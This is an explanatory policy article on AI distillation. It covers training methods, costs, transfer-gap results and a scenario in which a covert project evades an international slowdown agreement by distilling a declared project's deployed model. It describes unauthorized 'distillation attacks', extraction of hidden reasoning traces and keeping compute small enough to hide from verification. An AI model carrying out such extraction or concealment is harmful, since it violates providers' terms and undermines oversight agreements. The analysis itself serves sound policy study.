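# How a slower AI project can speed up a faster one through distillation

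## What distillation is, and who the slower and faster projects are

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. It also works on a competitor's model if the competitor sells access to it, which is why distillation has become a subject of congressional hearings and national-security policy.

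Through distillation, a slower AI project could speed up a faster one. Suppose one project works in the open and keeps to an agreed pace (a declared project), while another hides from the other parties to the agreement and does not limit its pace (a covert project). The declared project deploys a strong model, which lets outsiders use it. The covert project sends that model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. It then continues its own research from this higher level, as fast as it can.

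No international agreement to slow AI development is in force, so nobody has observed a covert project under one. Companies do distill one another's models, so there is evidence about the training step. The rest of the claim depends on modeling and argument.

### How developers make a language model

A language model turns text into more text, and its output depends on its parameters, or weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, includes a riddle that makes the stages of training easier to follow. The riddle describes something that looks dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. The answer is coffee beans.

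Developers start with pre-training, in which they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the public internet, and the model learns to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting base model has absorbed plenty of riddles and facts about coffee, but developers haven't yet trained it to answer questions, so it might well continue this riddle with another riddle.

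Developers then use supervised fine-tuning, training the base model on worked examples of the behavior they want, such as riddles followed by good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model toward those that score well. After this process, many current models write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that precedes the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* prints two responses to the riddle. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" immediately, then justifies it line by line. A reasoning model goes through a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before answering "coffee beans".

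The training stages build on each other. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that a model that can solve more problems after fine-tuning also learns more from reinforcement learning, because more of its attempts succeed. A teacher that supplies good training examples at an early stage can therefore improve the results of later stages too.

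### What a customer receives, and what a student can use

Outside programs usually reach a deployed model through an API, an interface that carries requests to the model and answers back. A customer who sends the riddle gets "coffee beans", perhaps with a short explanation, but not the model's weights, which stay on the owner's computers.

The reasoning trace and the probabilities behind each word usually stay there as well. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, explains that customers pay for the tokens (small pieces of text) that a model writes while reasoning, but the API does not show them. The probabilities would show how close "pencil" came to being chosen. In a sample API reply that Microsoft prints for an OpenAI model, the field for these probabilities is empty, and a 2025 page of Microsoft documentation lists them among the features that OpenAI's reasoning models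 do not support.

The text of the answers is still enough to train on. The student's owner collects a large and varied set of questions, stores the teacher's replies, and trains the student to produce similar ones. The riddle and its explained answer become one example among thousands or millions. If the set is good, the student gets better at riddles it has never seen. It seldom acquires all of the teacher's ability, and the part it misses is called the transfer gap.

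Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training, but it cannot reproduce a whole model, according to Toner (2026), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Someone still has to build the student's base model. Reinforcement learning also needs attempts by the student itself rather than by another model, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects.

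### How the word changed its meaning

Distillation originally had a narrower meaning. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to move the knowledge of a large model, too expensive to run for many users, into a small one. They credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. Their student learned to match the teacher's probabilities, including those for wrong answers. Given a picture of a BMW, a classifier assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but a far larger one than it assigns "carrot", and these ratios contain information about how the teacher generalizes. In the coffee riddle, a student would likewise learn that "pencil" was nearly right and "bicycle" was far off. On a test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained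 to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

A thesis from the same year, *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), already used the term more broadly, for any transfer of knowledge from a cumbersome model to a convenient one. Most people now use it to mean prompting a stronger model and training another model on its outputs, which Interconnects calls synthetic data. Distillation in this looser sense doesn't require access to the stronger model's probabilities, and the student doesn't have to be small. A covert project would presumably train the largest student it could.

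Developers who distill their own models can still use the richer signals. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that they may train the student on the teacher's probabilities or internal activations, whereas outsiders often have only its outputs. ARI's explainer *DeepSeek Distillation and AI IP Theft* calls training with full access to the teacher's parameters white-box distillation, and training on inputs and outputs alone black-box distillation.

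Leading AI developers routinely distill their own models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. Google, for example, makes its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner told the Senate committee. Distilled models can be much faster and run on fewer chips. The UK Government's guide *Model Distillation* compares a student of 8 billion parameters, which typically responds in under a tenth of a second on one chip, with a teacher of 70 billion, which may need several chips and several seconds. The student is not always weaker than its teacher. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because of good distillation from Opus.

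Unauthorized distillation uses the same training as authorized distillation, but without permission from the teacher's owner. It breaks the owner's terms of access, which commonly forbid using the outputs to build a competing model. Anthropic uses the term "distillation attacks", while CNAS uses "adversarial distillation" more narrowly, for extraction that serves a foreign adversary.

### Slower is different from behind

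A project has a level (how capable its best model is) and a pace (how quickly that level rises). A project can have the higher level and still be the slower one.

Suppose the declared project is at level 100 and gains 1 point a month, while the covert project is at 70 and gains 3 points a month from its own research. The covert project is behind but faster. Without distillation, it catches up in 15 months. If distillation lifts it to 90 at the start, it catches up in 5. It then overtakes the declared project only because its own research is faster. If it gained only half a point a month, it would never catch up, even with the same lift.

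*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, distinguishes three quantities. The capability gap is the distance between the two projects' levels. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the leader could halt and remain ahead. In the simplest version of the model, the follower advances by *a* + *δG* per month, where *a* comes from its own research and *δG* is a fixed share *δ* of the capability gap *G*. The second term represents everything that spreads from the leader, and it falls to zero as the gap closes. A leader that advances at least as fast as *a* never loses its lead, but a slower one eventually does if both projects keep going.

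In the worked example, the follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that halts, because the help it gets from the leader fades. At equal capability, the follower's own research runs at only about 13 percent of the leader's full speed. A covert project could therefore be slow by the standards of today's industry and still count as the faster one, because the declared project has stopped. A leader that normally puts half its computing capacity into capability research could cut that share to roughly 0.9 percent and still keep its lead. These figures follow from Gan's scenario assumptions and are not measurements. His second term also covers every kind of spread from leader to follower, so it does not separate out distillation's share.

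A higher level can also increase a project's pace. AI companies increasingly use their own models, some of them unreleased, to automate their research, as Toner noted, and a better student may be a better research assistant. For this reason, Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that distillation improves the copier's starting position for later models. If he is right, the covert project in the example would reach 90 and then start gaining more than 3 points a month.

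### Two settings

The first setting is today's market, where the teacher's owner is usually ahead and also moving fast, since no agreement holds it back. A competitor distills because it is cheaper and quicker than developing the same abilities independently, and it may also be short of chips. Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, because the teacher's owner runs the machines that generate the training data and the competitor pays only for what it uses. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Such cases can show that rivals have the means and motive to distill, but not what happens when the leader slows down, since no leader has done so yet.

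The second setting is an agreement to slow or halt frontier development. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists covert state-backed efforts inside member countries as one of the threats it faces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) works out how governments might check compliance with the draft's limits on research. The most capable violators Scher considers are states with good security and perhaps secret data centers. He also notes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop frontier capabilities research under the agreement but could keep serving their existing models. A covert project could then keep distilling from those models for as long as the agreement lasts.

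Other proposals let capability rise on a schedule, as in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. An agreement might also set a capability ceiling, which limits how capable declared projects' models may be. Either way, a covert project would have a reason to distill that commercial followers share, because distillation saves computation. The covert project must keep its data centers small enough to hide, and each answer it buys from another project's model reduces the computation it has to conceal.

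### Four other ways to gain from a rival

Distillation is easy to confuse with other channels, and they call for different defenses.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the teacher itself. Toner estimates that the weights of today's leading models probably take up several terabytes. The thief can run the model without limit, modify it and build on it. There is no transfer gap, so the stolen copy solves the coffee riddle exactly as the original does. Developers guard against theft with computer security and checks on their own staff, but these measures do little against distillation because, as CNAS stresses, a distiller never needs the weights.

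A rival can also learn the developer's methods, such as how it designed the model, how it ordered the training, and how it built and scored the practice riddles. Toner observes that such a secret may fit in a single sentence and often spreads when a researcher changes jobs. Whoever learns it still needs the data and computing power to use it. This channel matters a good deal under an agreement. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the *AI 2040* scenario, estimates that about 38 percent of total progress would leak to covert projects in usable form if developers published all their training code and algorithms, against 7 percent under the strictest secrecy. The estimate combines leaks of algorithms, data and weights, but doesn't count distillation from deployed models separately.

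Some developers release their models' weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and keep training it, and the developer can't cut off access by closing an account. Users can also see the model's probabilities and reasoning traces, so it can serve as a teacher for white-box distillation. A declared project's open-weight release would therefore be more useful to a covert project than API access to the same model.

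In the last channel, a covert project might use the rival's model to fix a bug in its training software or plan an experiment, without ever training on the replies. This help ends when the owner cuts off access, whereas a student model keeps what it has learned. In practice, the boundary between this channel and distillation is blurred. If the rival's model grades the student's attempts at the coffee riddle and the grades guide the student's reinforcement learning, that is distillation, because the student is learning from the rival's outputs. Using the rival's model to remove errors from human-written riddles is harder to classify, because the student trains on text that the model helped select or correct but didn't write. CNAS counts both grading and cleaning as distillation when the access is unauthorized.

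## How a model's answers become another model's abilities

A covert project that can only read a rival model's replies has to choose tasks, collect answers, discard the bad ones, train its student model on the rest and then continue with reinforcement learning. The training step has several variants, some of which are impossible with an API that returns only text.

### Choosing tasks

The questions determine what the student can learn, and good questions can be harder to get than answers. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that datasets for supervised fine-tuning have run to about a million prompts. He considers it especially hard to find prompts that come with a well-designed environment, where the student can practice later. Prompts for ordinary conversation are easier to find. For *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*,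 Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) took 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat.

The teacher can also write tasks. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes pipelines in which models generate new prompts from a few seed examples and modify existing ones. A teacher given the coffee riddle and a few others could write thousands more, with answers.

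### Collecting the work as well as the answer

A student trained only on the two-word answer "coffee beans" has to learn to get from the riddle to the answer in one step. A reasoning trace in which the teacher tests a pencil against each clue, rejects it and then tests coffee beans gives the student hundreds of smaller steps to predict, each easier than that single step. Lambert says that without reasoning tokens the data would be very hard to train on, which is why distillers try to extract those tokens from APIs that hide them.

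Examples in public datasets have grown longer. Stanford's 2023 Alpaca dataset had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*. The average example therefore grew from roughly 200 tokens to more than 8,000.

For an agent, a model that acts through software such as a web browser, the counterpart of a reasoning trace is the full record of a task. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) train web agents that write out their reasoning at every step, along with a numbered plan, their place in the plan, a note for later and an action such as a click. The browser executes only the action. But the agent sees only the latest page, so its only record of earlier steps is what it wrote. A student trained only on the clicks wouldn't learn to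 write the notes that later clicks depend on.

### Discarding bad answers

Even a strong teacher makes mistakes, and the student will learn those too unless someone removes them. A program can check many answers in mathematics and code. For web tasks, Ishmam and Marino keep a teacher's run only if it completed the task. DeepSeek filtered its own model's output in this way when it built the R1 reasoning model. It kept 600,000 correct reasoning examples and added about 200,000 of other kinds, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

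Filtering increases the compute needed to produce each example. If the teacher solves a task in 40 percent of its attempts, each example that is kept takes 2.5 attempts on average. When no program can check the answer, a model has to grade it, which takes further compute.

Filtering also helps prevent model collapse, where the outputs of models trained repeatedly on model-written text can become less varied. Lambert writes that developers largely avoid this by filtering strictly for quality, removing duplicates, using several different teacher models and including some human-written data.

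### What the teacher has to return

The training variants differ in who writes the text and in what the teacher's owner has to expose.

| Variant | Who writes the text | What the teacher returns | Possible with text alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching full probabilities | Anyone | Its probability for every possible next token | No |
| Training on the teacher's text | Teacher | Answers, ideally with reasoning | Yes |
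| On-policy distillation | Student | Its probability for each token the student wrote | No, but substitutes exist |
| Teacher as grader or corrector | Student, with any corrections by the teacher | Scores, criteria or rewritten steps | Yes |
| Teacher as task-writer | Depends on the training that follows | New questions | Yes |

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Let *cₜ* be the context at position *t*, meaning the question and everything written so far. Let *q*(*k* | *cₜ*) be the teacher's probability that token *k* comes next, and *p*(*k* | *cₜ*) the student's. Training then reduces the cross-entropy between the two, added up over all positions *t* and all tokens *k*:

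loss = −Σₜ Σₖ q(k | cₜ) log p(k | cₜ)

The loss is high wherever the student gives a low probability to a token that the teacher considers likely. Suppose the teacher, about to answer the riddle, gives "coffee" 90 percent, "pencil" 9 percent and "bicycle" 1 percent, while the student gives them 50, 25 and 25. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy at this position is 0.76. Of that, 0.36 is the teacher's own uncertainty, or entropy, which no change in the student can reduce. The remaining 0.40 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student:

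KL(q‖p) = Σₖ q(k) log( q(k) / p(k) )

This divergence is zero when the two distributions match. Because the entropy is fixed, reducing the cross-entropy reduces the divergence by the same amount.

A confident teacher's probabilities for wrong answers are often too small to affect training. Hinton and colleagues solved this with a temperature, *T*. A model first computes a raw score *zₖ*, called a logit, for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities:

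q(k) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ / T)

The denominator sums over all tokens *i* so that the probabilities add up to 1. Normally *T* is 1. At *T* = 2, the teacher's 90, 9 and 1 percent become about 70, 22 and 7, and "pencil" counts for more. The student trains at the same temperature and returns to *T* = 1 afterward. Raising the temperature also shrinks the training signal by a factor of *T*², so developers multiply it by *T*² when they combine it with ordinary training on correct answers.

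These small probabilities can teach a student about things it has never seen. Hinton and colleagues removed every handwritten 3 from the student's training examples, so the student could learn about 3s only from the probability of "3" that the teacher assigned to other digits. After the researchers adjusted one bias value, the student recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test.

Customers of the leading closed models can seldom train this way. A developer reports on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, like OpenAI's reasoning models, return no probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Another obstacle is that token-by-token comparison often requires teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens, as Lambert notes, and models from different developers usually don't.

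### Training on the teacher's text

If the API returns only text, the student can still learn to predict each token *yₜ* that the teacher wrote:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | cₜ)

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on examples that a model wrote. In the riddle, the loss at the answer is −log 0.5, or 0.69, and the probability the teacher assigns to "pencil" does not affect it. *SODA* (2026) calls this kind of fine-tuning the dominant approach to distilling from text alone.

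Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, derived the method for machine translation. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probabilities for whole answers, but the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. They therefore replaced the distribution with one high-probability answer per sentence. This was enough to train good students, even though that answer held on average only 1.3 percent of the teacher's probability for German–English translation.

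A distiller can also recover more of the distribution by asking the same question repeatedly. Sampled answers give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities and lead to the same training objective, according to *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines. Of a hundred replies to the riddle, about nine would be "pencil". If the owner hides the probabilities, a distiller can therefore still estimate them, but needs more queries.

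### Letting the student write

A student trained on the teacher's text sees only contexts that the teacher reached, but in use it continues from its own words. After an early mistake, it is in a context it never trained on and is more likely to err again. Lambert illustrates this with a classic result on imitation learning. If a student errs with probability *ε* per step in the teacher's contexts, its total error over *L* steps can grow in proportion to *εL²*. Training with correction in its own contexts can reduce this to *εL*. Lambert treats the result as an analogy for language models because its assumptions don't quite fit them.

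On-policy distillation provides that practice. The student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token of it. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, developed a general version with a choice of divergences. A common choice is

loss = average over the student's answers of Σₜ KL( p(· | cₜ) ‖ q(· | cₜ) )

where the dots stand for all possible next tokens. The divergence now runs from student to teacher. In the earlier direction, a student loses by missing anything the teacher might write, and a small student may spread itself too thin trying to cover everything. In this direction it loses by writing what the teacher wouldn't, so it tends to settle on one good way of answering. In practice, each token *yₜ* that the student writes gets a score:

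Aₜ = log q(yₜ | cₜ) − log p(yₜ | cₜ)

In the riddle, "bicycle" scores log 0.01 − log 0.25, or −3.2, and "coffee" scores +0.6. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely.

Thinking Machines shows a teacher's scores for a student's answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher penalized the words that began the wrong lines of thought but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from everything before it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the only feedback would have been that the answer was wrong. Denser feedback saves computation. Thinking Machines quotes figures from Alibaba's Qwen3 team in which reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 and gave a better result.

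An outsider can easily use this method with an open-weight teacher but usually not with a closed one, because the teacher has to return probabilities for text that the student wrote. The student also needs some prior training, because the scores can only favor answers that it already has some chance of writing. Thinking Machines therefore first trained its student to imitate a teacher's text.

Researchers have built substitutes that need only text. Chi and colleagues train an additional model, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. It gives every answer a score *D*. If *a* is the teacher's answer to a question and *b* the student's, the discriminator learns by reducing

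loss = −log σ( D(a) − D(b) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function *σ* turns any number *z* into one between 0 and 1, so the loss is small when *a* scores far above *b*. Meanwhile, the student uses reinforcement learning to raise *D*(*b*). The discriminator starts as a copy of the student and runs on the distiller's own computers, so the distiller needs only a stored set of teacher answers. But the discriminator has to keep learning along with the student. When the researchers froze it, the student began exploiting its flaws after about 300 training steps, with answers that grew to as many as 1,300 tokens. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes steadying the scores by also showing the discriminator the student's older answers.

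### The teacher as grader and corrector

A discriminator reduces an answer to a single number. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, get more detail by having the teacher write a rubric. For each question, the teacher gives four answers of its own, compares them with eight attempts by the student and lists four to twelve criteria. It then checks every attempt against every criterion, without being told who wrote the attempt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

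r = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here *wⱼ* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *vⱼ* is 1 if the attempt meets it and 0 if it doesn't. In one problem, the student had to find a whole number *n* for which *n*³ + 3*n*² + 2*n* + 1 is divisible by 2024. No such number exists, because the expression is always odd. One attempt factorized the expression correctly but missed the general proof. Another invented a derivation and guessed 337. The attempts scored 0.77 and 0.23 respectively under the rubric, and 0.70 and 0.55 under a judge that assigned one overall score.

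The teacher receives the student's eight attempts before it writes the rubric because training compares those attempts with one another. A criterion that all eight pass, or all eight fail, doesn't distinguish between them, so it provides no training signal.

Rubrics can be a better guide than the teacher's probabilities. In a test on competition mathematics, rubrics scored a correct attempt above a wrong one about 90 percent of the time, while the teacher's probability for the text did so only 35 percent of the time. Hong and colleagues suggest that the teacher assigns higher probabilities to fluent but flawed reasoning than to correct solutions in an unfamiliar style. They used a small student and problems with definite answers, so the advantage may not extend to essays or research plans. Still, an owner who withholds the teacher's probabilities may not be withholding the most useful signal.

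Grading requires much more access than buying a fixed set of answers. With eight attempts and up to twelve criteria, each question can need 96 verdicts, and new questions need grading throughout training. This is one reason to doubt that rivals rely on it heavily. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model, the component that scores attempts in reinforcement learning, as part of a campaign of more than 150,000 exchanges. Lambert thinks such numbers fit a small experiment, and that the strongest models cost too much to use as graders throughout training. The campaign's size supports his view. Even if every exchange had graded one attempt, with eight attempts per question, the campaign would have covered fewer than 19,000 questions, about as many as Hong and colleagues' mathematics set contains.

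The teacher can also correct the student's work. In Ishmam and Marino's method, the teacher reads the record of a failed web task, finds the earliest mistake and rewrites the steps from that point. In one task, the student had to buy several groceries and report the order codes. After the first purchase, its note for later steps mentioned only that it was clicking a search box. The teacher's version put the order code in the note and sent the browser back to the shop's page.

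Such corrections are in the teacher's phrasing, to which the student assigns low probability, so ordinary fine-tuning mostly trains the student to copy that phrasing. The action that fixes the failure accounts for only a few percent of the loss. Ishmam and Marino therefore have the teacher imitate the student's style, and they give more weight to the parts of the reasoning that make the right action more likely.

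### Continuing with reinforcement learning

After distillation, the student can practice without the teacher, provided that a program can check its attempts. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares several attempts at the same task, so a task that the student always fails gives it nothing to learn from. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

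1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Suppose a student model succeeds at a task once in a thousand tries. With eight attempts, it has a 0.8 percent chance of getting anything useful from the task. If distillation raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 57 percent, and the student gets something useful from about 70 times as many tasks with the same computation. These rates are invented, but they show why a few good examples at the start can save a great deal of practice.

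Developers can also start training a reasoning model without distillation. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the company first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long worked examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning.

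Beren, a blogger who works at the AI company Zyphra, cites R1-Zero as proof that teacher data helps but isn't necessary. A developer can also sample its own model many times and train on the rare successes, which he says works but wastes some computation. In his experience, getting the first successes is rarely the bottleneck. Building varied practice tasks that the model can't cheat on is harder, and a developer has to do that itself. On this view, a covert project that distills would save computation early in reinforcement learning but would still face most of the engineering.

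### What it costs

Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges in the three campaigns it disclosed in February 2026. If one project bought that many exchanges and each contained 2,000 tokens of usable teacher text, it would have 32 billion tokens, about three times as many as OpenThoughts 3.

The answers would cost $320,000 at $10 per million tokens, or $800,000 at $25. These prices are round figures for illustration, since actual prices differ between models and change often. Customers also pay for hidden reasoning. If that reasoning were four times as long as the visible text, the total would be five times as high.

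Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. If the student has 30 billion active parameters, one pass through the 32 billion tokens of data takes 6 × 30 billion × 32 billion, or about 5.8 × 10²¹ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take roughly 4,000 hours, and a hundred of them would take 40 hours. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, the training would cost about $10,000, a small fraction of the price of the answers.

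Training a frontier model takes far more compute. The low end of the International AI Safety Report's range for pre-training is 10,000 chips running for two weeks, or about 3.4 million chip-hours, more than 800 times as many as in the example.

Part of the difference is the teacher's computation, which can exceed the computation used to train the student. Thinking Machines estimated that, for 400,000 prompts, generating the teacher's answers took 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations and training the student on them took 3.8 × 10²⁰.

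The example also starts from a finished base model. Pre-training the same student on an assumed 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly 470 times as many as the distillation, though a project could avoid this by starting from an open-weight model. The example leaves out staff, failed experiments, answers that the filter rejects and the effort of obtaining accounts against the owner's wishes. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, which took 17,920 GPU-hours in the Qwen3 comparison for a student of only 8 billion parameters. That is more than four times the chip time of the example's whole distillation run.

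## How much ability transfers, and where it stops

A student's score after distillation doesn't show how much the teacher contributed, because the student already had some ability. A more useful measure is the share of the original difference that distillation closes:

share closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

If distillation raises a student's score from 20 to 27 and its teacher scores 31, it has closed 7 of the 11 points between them, or 64 percent. The remaining 4 points are the transfer gap.

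### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Those scores come from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), in which Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested how much small models could learn from OpenAI's ChatGPT. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the small models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70 percent of the small models' answers as equal or better.

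On tests with definite answers, however, covering general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the students did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Training on more ChatGPT data didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

The students had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student also did so 81 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the original model. That was almost as often as ChatGPT itself did on a second try. In one example, the best student answered a technical question with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content of the student's answer was wrong.

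The 64 percent came from a narrower experiment, in which the 13-billion-parameter student trained only on about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of a factual test. The student's score rose from 20 to 27. Training on the much larger set of general conversations had lowered the same model's score to 15. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying a specific skill was feasible, but that copying ChatGPT as a whole would require a better base model or an enormous and far more varied dataset.

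### DeepSeek-R1's students

Less than two years later, DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models on about 800,000 examples that it had produced with R1, and did no reinforcement learning afterward. It also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning alone, for comparison. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in percent correct on a single attempt:

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
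|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored 3 to 9 points below R1, depending on the test. The model in the last row started from the same base model and had more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, but it scored 25.6 points lower than the student on AIME.

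Smaller models depended even more on the teacher. In DeepSeek's early attempts, reinforcement learning produced no meaningful AIME gains in models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive. A 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics did improve, but only to 22.3 percent, while the distilled model of the same size reached 55.5 percent.

This comparison leaves out the computation used to train R1. It also tests only one reinforcement learning recipe, and a better one might narrow the difference.

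Several changes could explain why imitation worked so much better in 2025 than in 2023, and no experiment separates their effects. The most obvious is that the 2023 students were trained only on finished answers, while R1's students were also trained on the reasoning, which gave them smaller steps to learn.

Base models had also improved, and the datasets had grown. OpenThoughts 3, for example, is more than 60 times the size of the largest dataset that Gudibande and colleagues used. DeepSeek tested its students on mathematics, science and code, the subjects for which it had made reasoning data. The 2023 students also did well when they were tested on subjects that their training data covered.

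The two results are therefore more compatible than they look. Gudibande and colleagues favored the view that a model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces may teach the model to use far more of what it already knows.

### When a better teacher stops helping

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, looked for a formula that predicts how good a student will be. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss on ordinary web text. A lower loss means better predictions of the next token. Their formula is

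Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here *Lₛ* is the student's loss, *Lₜ* is the teacher's, and *L₀* is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. *N* is the student's number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in its distillation data. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their experiments. The formula predicted losses to within about 1 percent.

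Everything after the plus sign is the student's shortfall relative to the teacher. Its last factor shrinks, with diminishing returns, as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, so a student with unlimited size and data would match its teacher. The teacher's size and training data matter only through *Lₜ*, so a small teacher with long training is as good as a large one with the same loss.

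A better teacher has a lower *Lₜ*, which helps the student, but it is also harder to imitate, which raises the first two factors of the shortfall. Past a certain point the second effect is larger, and improving the teacher further makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It depends on how good the teacher is relative to what the student could have learned without it, rather than on their sizes alone. If the student is larger, the teacher can be better before this happens.

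The formula also helps to show when distillation saves computation. Suppose the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, and both train on 20 tokens per parameter. If training the student takes 1 unit of computation, running the teacher on the student's data takes about 3.3 units, and training the teacher takes 100. A developer who wants only one student and has no teacher should therefore use all the available computation to train the student directly, as Busbridge and colleagues found. But distillation can take much less computation than ordinary training if somebody else has already trained the teacher, as with a declared project's deployed model.

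Ordinary training catches up with distillation if the developer has enough data and computation, though this takes longer for larger students. Distillation lets a model of a given size reach a certain level sooner, but in these experiments it didn't raise the level the model could eventually reach.

The constants would not help a covert project. They apply to pre-training on a teacher's full output probabilities, which API customers seldom get, and they predict loss on web text rather than skill at mathematics or programming.

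### Gains from reasoning and agent data

The best public measurements of the kind of distillation an outsider can do come from two open projects that Lambert cites. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the reasoning examples in OpenThoughts 3. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as an agent, using 100,000 records of a teacher attempting tasks on a computer. Alibaba had already trained both starting models to follow instructions, so the gains come on top of that training.

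| Student | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 7 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 69.0 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 53.7 |
| | Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice (expert questions) | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| | Average of 12 tests | 24.0 | 55.3 |
| Agent, 32 billion parameters | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 29.1 | 54.0 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.5 | 26.2 |
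| | Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 28.9 | 32.4 |
| | Average of 7 tests | 22.8 | 44.8 |

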